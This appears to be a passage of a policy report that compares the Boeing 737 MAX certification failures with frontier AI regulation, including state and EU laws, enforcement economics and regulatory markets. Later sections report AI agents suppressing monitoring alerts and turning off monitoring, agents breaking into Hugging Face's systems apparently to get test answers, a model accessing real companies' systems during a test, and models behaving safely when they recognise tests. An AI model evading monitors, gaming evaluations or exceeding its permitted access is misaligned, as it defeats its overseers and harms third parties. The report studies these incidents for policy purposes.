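Boeing's documents show an unusually clear link between the rivalry with Airbus and the decisions about MCAS. The rivalry led Boeing to update the 737, the training promise helped sell the updated plane, and employees played down MCAS partly to protect that promise. This evidence is much more direct than the statistical link between airlines' profits and their accidents.

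But Airbus faced the same competition, and no comparable fault in the A320neo has caused a crash. Competition alone was therefore not enough to cause the MAX crashes. Boeing had fallen behind, and it was updating an older design that sat too low to the ground for large engines. The MAX fits the idea that companies take more risks when they fall behind, though Fernández Domingos and Han found only weak experimental evidence for it.

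Relying on one sensor was a serious engineering mistake of the kind certification exists to catch. Companies make mistakes even without competitors, but Boeing's wish to avoid simulator training gave its staff a reason not to draw attention to this one.

**Management culture.** Employees told the committee that financial decisions had gradually displaced engineering ones since Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares while it developed the MAX, so competition had not left it unable to pay for safety work. The 787 had similar problems. Battery fires grounded it in 2013, and investigators later found poor FAA oversight and flawed safety assumptions.

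The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. The international review found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX's new design and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. More staff would probably have helped, but they would also have needed the missing test results and managers willing to support them.

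**Pilots and maintenance.** Lion Air had a poor safety record, and a repair company had supplied the faulty sensor on the plane that crashed. But both Lion Air pilots had thousands of hours on 737s, and Boeing's test pilot had also been slow to respond in the simulator. Boeing had talked at least one airline out of simulator training. Better training might have saved both planes, so the pilots' mistakes may be partly a result of the promise about training Boeing made to win orders.

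The evidence best supports the conclusion that competition gave Boeing a motive to keep MCAS inconspicuous, and that weak oversight and the delegation of certification work to Boeing let Boeing do so. It is much harder to say whether Boeing would have built a safer plane without Airbus, because shareholders would still have wanted lower costs.

Boeing also probably did not knowingly accept the danger. By early 2020 the crashes had cost it nearly $19 billion. If Boeing had weighed only that loss against the Southwest discount, even a 1 or 2 percent chance of the loss would have justified paying the discount. Race models usually assume that a company knows how much risk it is taking. At Boeing, pressure seems to have made people less likely to ask about the risk or report it, so the managers deciding did not know how large it was.

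### A weaker standard with only two rivals

Boeing and Airbus had almost the whole market for large airliners, but this did not protect passengers. The risk of losing a large order from a longtime customer to Airbus was enough to change Boeing's plans. A market with few companies can therefore still produce a damaging race if each sale is valuable and customers can switch.

Boeing and Airbus also didn't have much reason to police each other. American nuclear operators feared that an accident at one plant might close all of them, which helped the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) work. But a crash caused by a fault in a Boeing plane could send customers to Airbus.

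The MAX shows how competition can lower a standard in practice while the law stays the same. In the race model with µ and e at 1 and no team knowing anyone's capability, a floor of 0.5 held the risk at 50 percent however many teams joined. If each team beyond the second weakens the floor by 0.02 in practice, the risk again rises with the number of teams, to 56 percent with five and 66 percent with ten. Without a floor, the risks would be 80 and 90 percent respectively.

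The figure of 0.02 is invented, and the MAX case cannot be used to estimate the real one because Boeing had only one large rival throughout. A regulator overseeing ten companies might resist each of them more easily, since none would be as important to the economy as Boeing. But it would also have to spread its specialists more thinly, as the FAA did after airline deregulation.

### Repairs and the 2020 law

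The top safety issues in the FAA's review of the grounded plane were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activation. Boeing changed the software so that it compared both sensors and activated only once for each high reading. The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried hard to avoid. It lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after 20 months.

Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced part of this process, the FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A later review by the inspector general was less critical. It found that the FAA's steps after the crashes broadly followed its own process for assessing risk, though with some weaknesses, according to HSToday.

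Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It dealt with several of the gaps that the MAX had exposed:

- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including information about systems that can act without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must approve the employees that a company selects to act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties.
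- The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates approval of a new safety-critical feature.

These changes kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. Two months later, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, the DOT Office of Inspector General still doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations.

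The law also barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions, and its chief executive said it might cancel the MAX 10. That December, Congress lifted the deadline for both versions but required two other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. Congress thus waived the strictest part of the new standard the first time it threatened an important product, though the compromise may have been reasonable, since pilots who fly several versions of a plane benefit from similar cockpits.

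### The door plug and production limits

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and not put back the four bolts that held it in place. The fault was in how Boeing built the plane, whereas the 2020 law had mostly dealt with how the FAA approved designs.

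Boeing had also received warnings about its factory. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, told the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was damaging quality and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. Pierson, who had served in the military, later testified that when he suggested temporarily halting production, the programme head replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization". Boeing continued to increase production.

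After the door plug failed, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX planes a month. This limit on speed meant Boeing could not gain by working faster than its quality checks allowed. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after reviewing the production lines.

The FAA also began to return some of the work it had taken back from Boeing. Since 2019, FAA inspectors had issued the final safety certificate for each new MAX. From September 2025, the agency let Boeing's staff issue some of these certificates again, alternating weeks with its own inspectors. The FAA can now compare the two sets of inspections, which it could not do when it handed over most of the work on the original MAX.

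### The last two versions

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker*) and the MAX 10 on 20 October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the MAX 10 was the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, including those on safety assessments and on how pilots interact with the plane. Its certification took nearly 1,000 test flights. Boeing waited five years for the approval, and the first delivery is expected in 2027, according to *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* (Werner, 2026).

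The long wait for the MAX 10's approval is some evidence that the FAA has become harder to rush, although design problems caused part of the delay. Boeing still had 1,555 orders for the plane when approval came. Airbus's order books were full for years ahead, which made it harder for impatient airlines to switch. An AI developer whose customers could move to a rival within days would press harder for a quick decision.

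The approval also triggered deadlines for the safety improvements that Congress had demanded in 2022. They include a better way of handling false sensor readings like those that activated MCAS. Boeing has to build the improvements into newly certified 737s from October 2027, but MAX planes already in service don't need them until October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

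## The AI laws in force and the minimum they set

The 737 MAX had to meet a release standard, though the FAA applied it badly. No American statute sets one for frontier AI. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require large developers to publish safety plans and follow them, but each company decides how demanding its plan is. The European Union requires testing and can take a dangerous model off the market, though developers do not need its approval before release. The US government has nonetheless held back some models under an unpublished testing framework.

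### What each law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, and all three state laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later.

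| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | All general-purpose models, with safety duties mainly above 10^25 operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Over $500 million a year | Same | Same | None |
| Must publish | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus audit results | Summary of training data; most safety documents go to the regulator |
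| Must test | Whatever the company's framework promises | Same | Same, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | State-of-the-art evaluations, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour |
| Must secure | Unreleased weights, as the framework describes | Same | Same | The model and its hardware, to an "adequate" level |
| Must report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code of practice) |
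| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop an unsafe model | None | None | None | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

The state laws are about catastrophic risk. California and New York define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

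- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition seems to leave out a hacker who closely directs a model through a cyberattack, however costly the attack.

Most of the duties in these laws are disclosure floors:

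| Duty or power | Where it applies | Kind of floor |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and a report on each new model | Three states | Disclosure floor |
| Report serious incidents | Three states and EU | Disclosure floor |
| Follow the published framework | Three states | Disclosure floor, plus whatever level of safety the company has promised |
| Undergo a yearly audit | Illinois | Testing floor |
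| Evaluate models for serious risks | EU | Testing floor |
| Reduce those risks and secure the model | EU | Safety requirement with no set level |
| Restrict or withdraw a dangerous model | EU | Part of a release standard, but without approval in advance |

### Plans that companies write for themselves

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law does not prescribe the company's approach to these subjects. For example, the framework must describe the company's approach to outside assessments, but the company does not have to commission any.

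A developer could therefore comply fully while choosing a low level of safety. For example, a company might promise two days of testing for each model, accept a high risk of misuse and hire no outside testers. If it publishes this plan, follows it and reports the results truthfully, it has probably met its obligations. California's legislators accepted this when they chose to begin with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and is meant to produce evidence for later policy. It lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make.

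The law may reward companies for promising less, because a company can break it by failing to follow its own framework but not by having an undemanding one. Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance each year of missing any particular promise. It can expect two violations a year if its framework contains 40 promises, and half a violation if it contains ten. At the maximum fine, the longer framework costs it an average of $2 million a year and the shorter one $500,000. A large developer could easily afford either sum, but it might worry about a lawsuit from the state attorney general.

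Anthropic seems to have separated its legal promises from its more ambitious ones. In December 2025 it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further. Legal caution would explain this, though a company might also want the freedom to change its policy as it learns.

Some parts of SB 53 push companies towards stronger frameworks. A company has to explain in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, so a framework that never improves will look worse as others improve. The company must publish any material change to the framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It may redact documents to protect trade secrets or security, but has to describe what it removed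 and keep the full version for five years.

An enforceable plan could also help the company that writes it. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm can slow its rivals by convincingly committing to more safety, and a promise is more convincing if breaking it is illegal. But SB 53 lets the company replace the promise and wait up to a month to explain why, which limits how much rivals can rely on it.

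SB 53 gives all large developers the same duties but does not hold them to the same level of safety. In the race model with e at 1 and public capabilities, a floor of 0.5 let a leader that was 0.3 ahead choose a safety level of 0.8. If the runner-up's plan commits it to only 0.2, the same leader can choose no more than 0.5 without being overtaken. One rival's modest plan therefore lowers the safety of a more careful company, and a larger field is more likely to include such a rival.

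SB 53 may still do some good among the companies with the weakest practices. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted published frameworks as best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law probably requires little change from companies that already did so and more from the rest.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York came closer to setting a release standard. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment she had negotiated,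 the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the entire act with text close to California's law and left out the ban.

A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, whereas California's must describe how it "approaches" each one. Both states require quarterly summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally, unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule. In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule. The office can also make rules, which might let it demand better plans without a new statute. Large developers will help fund the office, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

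Of the three, only Illinois sets a minimum for testing. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. They must also publish information about the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as part of a broader move from self-reporting to independent verification.

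The audit makes it harder for a company to promise tests and then skip them, but it does much less to prevent a weak plan. If a company promises two days of testing in its framework and completes them, a compliance auditor has little to object to. Audits could still help companies that would like to be careful if their rivals were, because each could see whether the others had kept their promises.

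California had considered a similar rule. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no audit requirement. Late amendments also removed internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosures and contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

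As Stan reported, the six signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois will require large developers to do so. If the signatories keep that promise, the Illinois rule will mostly matter for developers outside the Accord and for any signatories that later want to stop hiring auditors.

State laws can differ without giving any large developer an advantage over another. Every large developer that operates in all three states has to meet the strictest version of each duty, which includes reporting incidents within 72 hours and undergoing the Illinois audit. New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains, so a developer cannot avoid it by having its headquarters elsewhere.

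### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its main safety duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks serious enough to affect the European market or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold because of their capabilities.

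A code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, spells out how companies can meet these duties. Its safety chapter works roughly as follows:

1. The company writes a framework that includes criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.
2. It evaluates the model, normally with help from independent outside evaluators.
3. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria.
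4. It sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, usually by the time of release.
5. It reports serious incidents within 2 days if critical infrastructure fails, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

The third step resembles a release standard, but the company chooses the pass mark. Unlike the American states, the EU has a regulator that can reject the company's judgement. The Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can object that a company's safeguards are inadequate even if the company followed its own plan. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can demand further safeguards or restrict the model. A developer with low safety standards would therefore find it harder to comply fully in the EU than in California. The Act gives no figure for acceptable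 risk, so how much harder depends on what the Commission decides in each case.

The EU's system is less public than California's. Developers publish California's model reports on their websites, whereas comparable EU disclosures go to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This lets regulators see more sensitive material, but rivals learn less about each other's precautions, so the rules do less to assure a careful company that others are being careful too.

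Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The list did not include leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that did not sign have the same legal duties under the Act if they offer models in the EU, but they have to show in some other way that they comply, so the detailed steps they take may differ.

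The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so it is uncertain how far the EU's rules cover a model that a company uses only internally. SB 53 is clearer because it requires companies to assess the risks of internal use, but it lets them decide what to do about those risks.

### Which models and companies the thresholds miss

Lawmakers use computing power as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of weights in the model times the number of pieces of text in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion pieces of text would take about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's line but less than a quarter of the American states' line of 10^26. The same model would need about 83 trillion pieces of text to reach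 the states' line.

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so the figure can be compared fairly directly with the law's threshold. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed that threshold.

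SB 53 applies to particular models as well as to companies. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 operations, it counts as a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. But the framework, the model reports and the incident reports are required only for models above that threshold. For smaller models, SB 53 just encourages developers to report incidents. Its whistleblower protections cover employees who warn of catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's smaller models too.

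Anthropic may therefore have published safety information about many of its 2026 models voluntarily, though outsiders could easily have assumed the law required it. A rival that had never trained a model above the law's threshold would not be covered by the law at all, regardless of its revenue or how capable its models were.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew a similar conclusion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He argued that rules should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, and that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. The threshold was probably not the only obstacle. Because the break-in caused no reported injuries or billion-dollar losses, SB 53 would have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get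 around its controls, the deception had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it had happened outside any test designed to provoke it. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event much better.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic has proposed since June, would bring in more models for a while. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. But training methods keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months.

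Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. A definition based on computing power lets developers tell in advance, but outsiders have trouble verifying it. Developers usually keep the figures secret, which is why Anthropic's disclosure surprised people.

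The revenue test also exempts developers that train very large models but earned $500 million or less in the previous calendar year from writing a framework. They must still publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53's fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A well-funded newcomer could reach the frontier before it has much revenue. It could also earn billions in its first year of sales and remain exempt from the main duties until the following January. This exemption is a problem if the purpose is to make additional competitors less dangerous, because the newest competitors are the most likely to qualify for it.

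Lawmakers had reasons to exempt small companies. A spending test, like the one Anthropic has proposed as an alternative to its revenue test, would cover a rich newcomer while still exempting a small one.

The state laws mostly do not cover companies that adapt someone else's model unless those companies do a great deal of training themselves. A Senate amendment to Illinois SB 315 treats an unaffiliated company that modifies a frontier model as a frontier developer only if it meets the definition for the modified version. The states have avoided placing a weak floor on the adapting company alone, which backfired in the model of Laufer and colleagues, but they have not placed duties on both the original developer and the adapting company.

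### The federal government's unpublished tests

The US federal government has done more than any state to stop particular models. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) gives this account and concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

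As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The arrangement therefore includes the power to keep a model off the market, which is the most forceful part of a release standard, but no published level of safety that a model must reach.

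This could make developers more careful, since losing their best models for nearly three weeks is expensive. It is probably also better than a disclosure law at keeping out a model that officials find alarming. But companies cannot aim to meet a secret standard, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it equally to rivals. It also gives a careful leading developer little assurance that its rivals must be careful too. Some tests have to stay secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass them, but the government could publish the level of risk it will accept.

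### Three bills and the fate of state law

Three proposals in Congress would write federal testing into law. None had passed when Hashim and colleagues compared them in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
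| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval needed before release | Yes, and they apply before internal use too |
| Speed rule | No | No | Allowed |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act mainly sets a testing floor, but it also includes a power to block models. A developer could complete its process without meeting any fixed level of safety, unless the government stepped in. The MONITOR Act would set a release standard, and Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Its strictness would depend on the conditions for approval.

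The SAFE AI Act would do the most to keep a developer's safety from depending on how many rivals it has. Its standards would apply before a company used a model internally, so a developer could not get ahead by using unreleased models that had not met them. The regulator could also require a set amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt development almost immediately, without the 18-month wait for most of the other measures. The act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

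Proposals in Congress on state AI laws have changed within a few months. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan and others. It still aimed to prevent a patchwork of state rules by setting uniform national standards, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

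California and New York have prepared for federal rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Both states can also let companies satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least as strict.

A uniform national rule would save companies some paperwork, but large American developers already face the same state laws, so it isn't needed to put them on equal terms. How strict Congress made the rule would matter more. A federal law that overrode the states and required only disclosure would cancel the Illinois audits before the first one was due and prevent any state from adopting a release standard later.

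## Detecting and punishing violations

The AI laws now in force penalize violations, but whether those penalties can hold many competing developers to a minimum safety standard depends on how likely the authorities are to notice a violation and how much a developer gains from it.

### When obeying the law pays

A developer that cares only about money complies if

q × (F + D) ≥ G.

Here q is the chance that somebody catches the violation, F is the fine, D is the cost of any delay the authorities then impose, and G is the gain from skipping the safety work. If skipping a test earns a developer $50 million and the authorities catch half of all violations, the fine and the delay together must cost the developer at least $100 million to offset that gain.

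Extra rivals can raise the gain from breaking a safety rule. Suppose developers split sales of $1 billion a month equally, and one of them skips a required safety test, launches a month early and takes a tenth of its rivals' sales for that month. With two developers, the rival sells $500 million, so the gain is $50 million. With five developers the gain is $80 million, and with ten it is $90 million. A fine of $120 million with a 50 percent chance of detection costs a violator $60 million on average, which is enough to deter a violation when there are two developers but not when there are five or ten.

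The gain doesn't always grow with the number of rivals. In Polborn's model it shrinks, so the same fine would deter more.

The fines in the state laws are tiny compared with frontier developers' revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of 2 November. That is about $128,000 a minute, so SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals less than eight minutes of revenue. If the state had a 10 percent chance of catching a violation, the expected fine would be $100,000, or less than one minute of revenue. Revenue gives an idea of the sales that a head start could bring, though it is not profit.

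The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at 3 percent of worldwide turnover. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn $68 billion a year, and 3 percent of that is about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. But the AI Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which greatly lowers the maximum for a company growing this fast. Anthropic earned $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and four quarters like that would put the maximum fine at about $170 million, less than a day's revenue a year later.

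Companies have reasons to obey besides fines. If a violation is proven, the developer could lose customers, employees or government contracts, and these losses may matter more than a fine of $1 million.

### Why blocking a model deters more than a fine

A developer that pays a fine keeps its head start unless the authorities also block its model. Suppose that in the earlier example the regulator catches half of all violations before release, and blocks the model as well as imposing the $120 million fine. A violator then gains only if it isn't caught.

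| Developers | Gain from skipping the test | Average result with a fine | Average result with a fine and a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $50 million | −$10 million | −$35 million |
| Five | $80 million | +$20 million | −$20 million |
| Ten | $90 million | +$30 million | −$15 million |

With the block, skipping the test loses money no matter how many developers there are. The gain is at most $100 million, a tenth of all sales, and a violator keeps it only half the time.

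Forced delay can be expensive. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days. At the company's third-quarter revenue rate, a 19-day withdrawal would cost about $1.2 billion if those models brought in a third of revenue and their users bought nothing else from Anthropic. The real loss was probably much smaller, since sales were lower in June and many customers could use an older model. Even a tenth of $1.2 billion would be more than a hundred times SB 53's maximum fine.

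Competition can make this threat stronger. When several rivals offer similar models, a blocked developer's customers can leave more easily, so a delay hurts the developer more. Regulators may also be more willing to withdraw a model if hospitals and banks have alternatives.

Blocking a model works best before release. If the authorities withdraw a model after three months, the developer has already had three months of extra sales. But blocking release does not prevent harm that a model causes during testing.

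### Who does the checking

A company's own staff see problems first and know the systems best, but they depend on the company for their jobs, as Boeing's representatives did. Companies also leave much of the monitoring to software. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or use written instructions to restrain them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring.

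Private auditors are more independent, but a developer that hires its own auditor can replace one it finds too strict. A developer can't replace government inspectors, and they can demand documents it would rather keep private. But there are few of them. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety, fewer than the FAA had for overseeing Boeing alone. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that the state's attorney general announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

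If the number of inspectors stays the same, each new developer lowers the chance of catching a given violation. Suppose that chance falls from 50 to 25 percent in the example with ten developers. The expected fine is then $30 million, and a violator keeps its $90 million gain three times out of four. Skipping the test now earns $37.5 million on average, even though the regulator still blocks every violator it catches. More rivals can therefore weaken enforcement in two ways, by raising the gain from a violation and by spreading inspectors more thinly.

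### Paying private regulators to be strict

A government with too few inspectors could license private companies to do the inspections. Under this system, called a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets, and every AI company must use a licensed private regulator to show that it meets them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay these regulators.

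1. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, which cost it 1. With good tests, it catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time. Without them, it catches nobody.
2. The AI companies see what their regulator has chosen and then decide whether to develop safely. In the main example, an unsafe company works one and a half times as fast but has a 60 percent risk of disaster.
3. If a regulator catches an unsafe company, the company has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

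The government could pay a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches, but this would not give the regulator a reason to invest in good tests. Companies behave safely when they see good tests, so the regulator catches nobody. With a bounty of 2, a regulator with good tests would earn 0.2 on average from a company that stayed unsafe (0.6 × 2 − 1), but it loses 1 when the company behaves safely. The regulator does better by not investing, and the companies then go back to being unsafe. A larger bounty does not help, because the regulator would still have nobody to catch.

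Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant" payment instead. The government pays the regulator 1.2 whether or not it catches anyone, but takes the money back if the regulator misses a violation. A regulator with good tests keeps the payment and makes 0.2, because the companies it oversees behave safely. The companies behave unsafely if the regulator lacks good tests, and it then loses the payment and makes nothing, so investing in good tests is the better choice.

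In the simulations, vigilant payment led many, but not all, regulators to invest. Companies sometimes got into the habit of developing safely regardless of what their regulator did. Some regulators then cut their spending, and unsafe development returned. Larger payments would keep more regulators investing, but would also slow companies down when the danger was low.

Vigilant payment works only if the government can discover violations that private regulators missed. Bova and colleagues assume that it always does. If it discovers only a fraction d of them, their equations imply that the payment must exceed 1/d, which is 2 if the government finds half of the missed violations and 10 if it finds a tenth. Bova and colleagues also point out that private regulators can add to the government's own inspectors but cannot replace them.

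The model also omits the possibility that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. It includes only two companies in each race, so it cannot show whether the scheme would work with ten. The audits planned under Illinois law and the White House Accord are further from vigilant payment, because the developer hires the auditor.

### How far to trust the tests

Even an honest inspector will miss an unsafe model if the tests are poor, and some dangerous abilities are hard to measure directly. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no definitive test of "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The company relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

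Models may also know that they are being tested. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). METR also investigated and thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. On either account, the agents understood that they were being evaluated.

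A model that recognises tests can look much safer than it is. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 real uses. If it behaves the same way in tests, 3,000 tests have a 5 percent chance of missing the problem. But if it recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves safely in those, only 300 tests can reveal the problem, and the chance of missing it rises to 74 percent.

The opposite mistake, treating the real world as a test, can also be dangerous because a model may then do things it would otherwise avoid. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed login details that it believed were within the scope of the test.

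Tests are more reliable at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a secure system, for example, might succeed if testers prompted it differently. Developers often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, which makes testing more dangerous. A testing floor would require every new developer to run these tests, so it could increase total risk if it didn't also require strong security.

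### The first complaint under SB 53

The Midas Project, an outside AI watchdog, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 within about a week of GPT-5.3-Codex's release. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that category. The group argued that OpenAI's published framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company appeared not to have put them in place.

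OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it was confident it had obeyed the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

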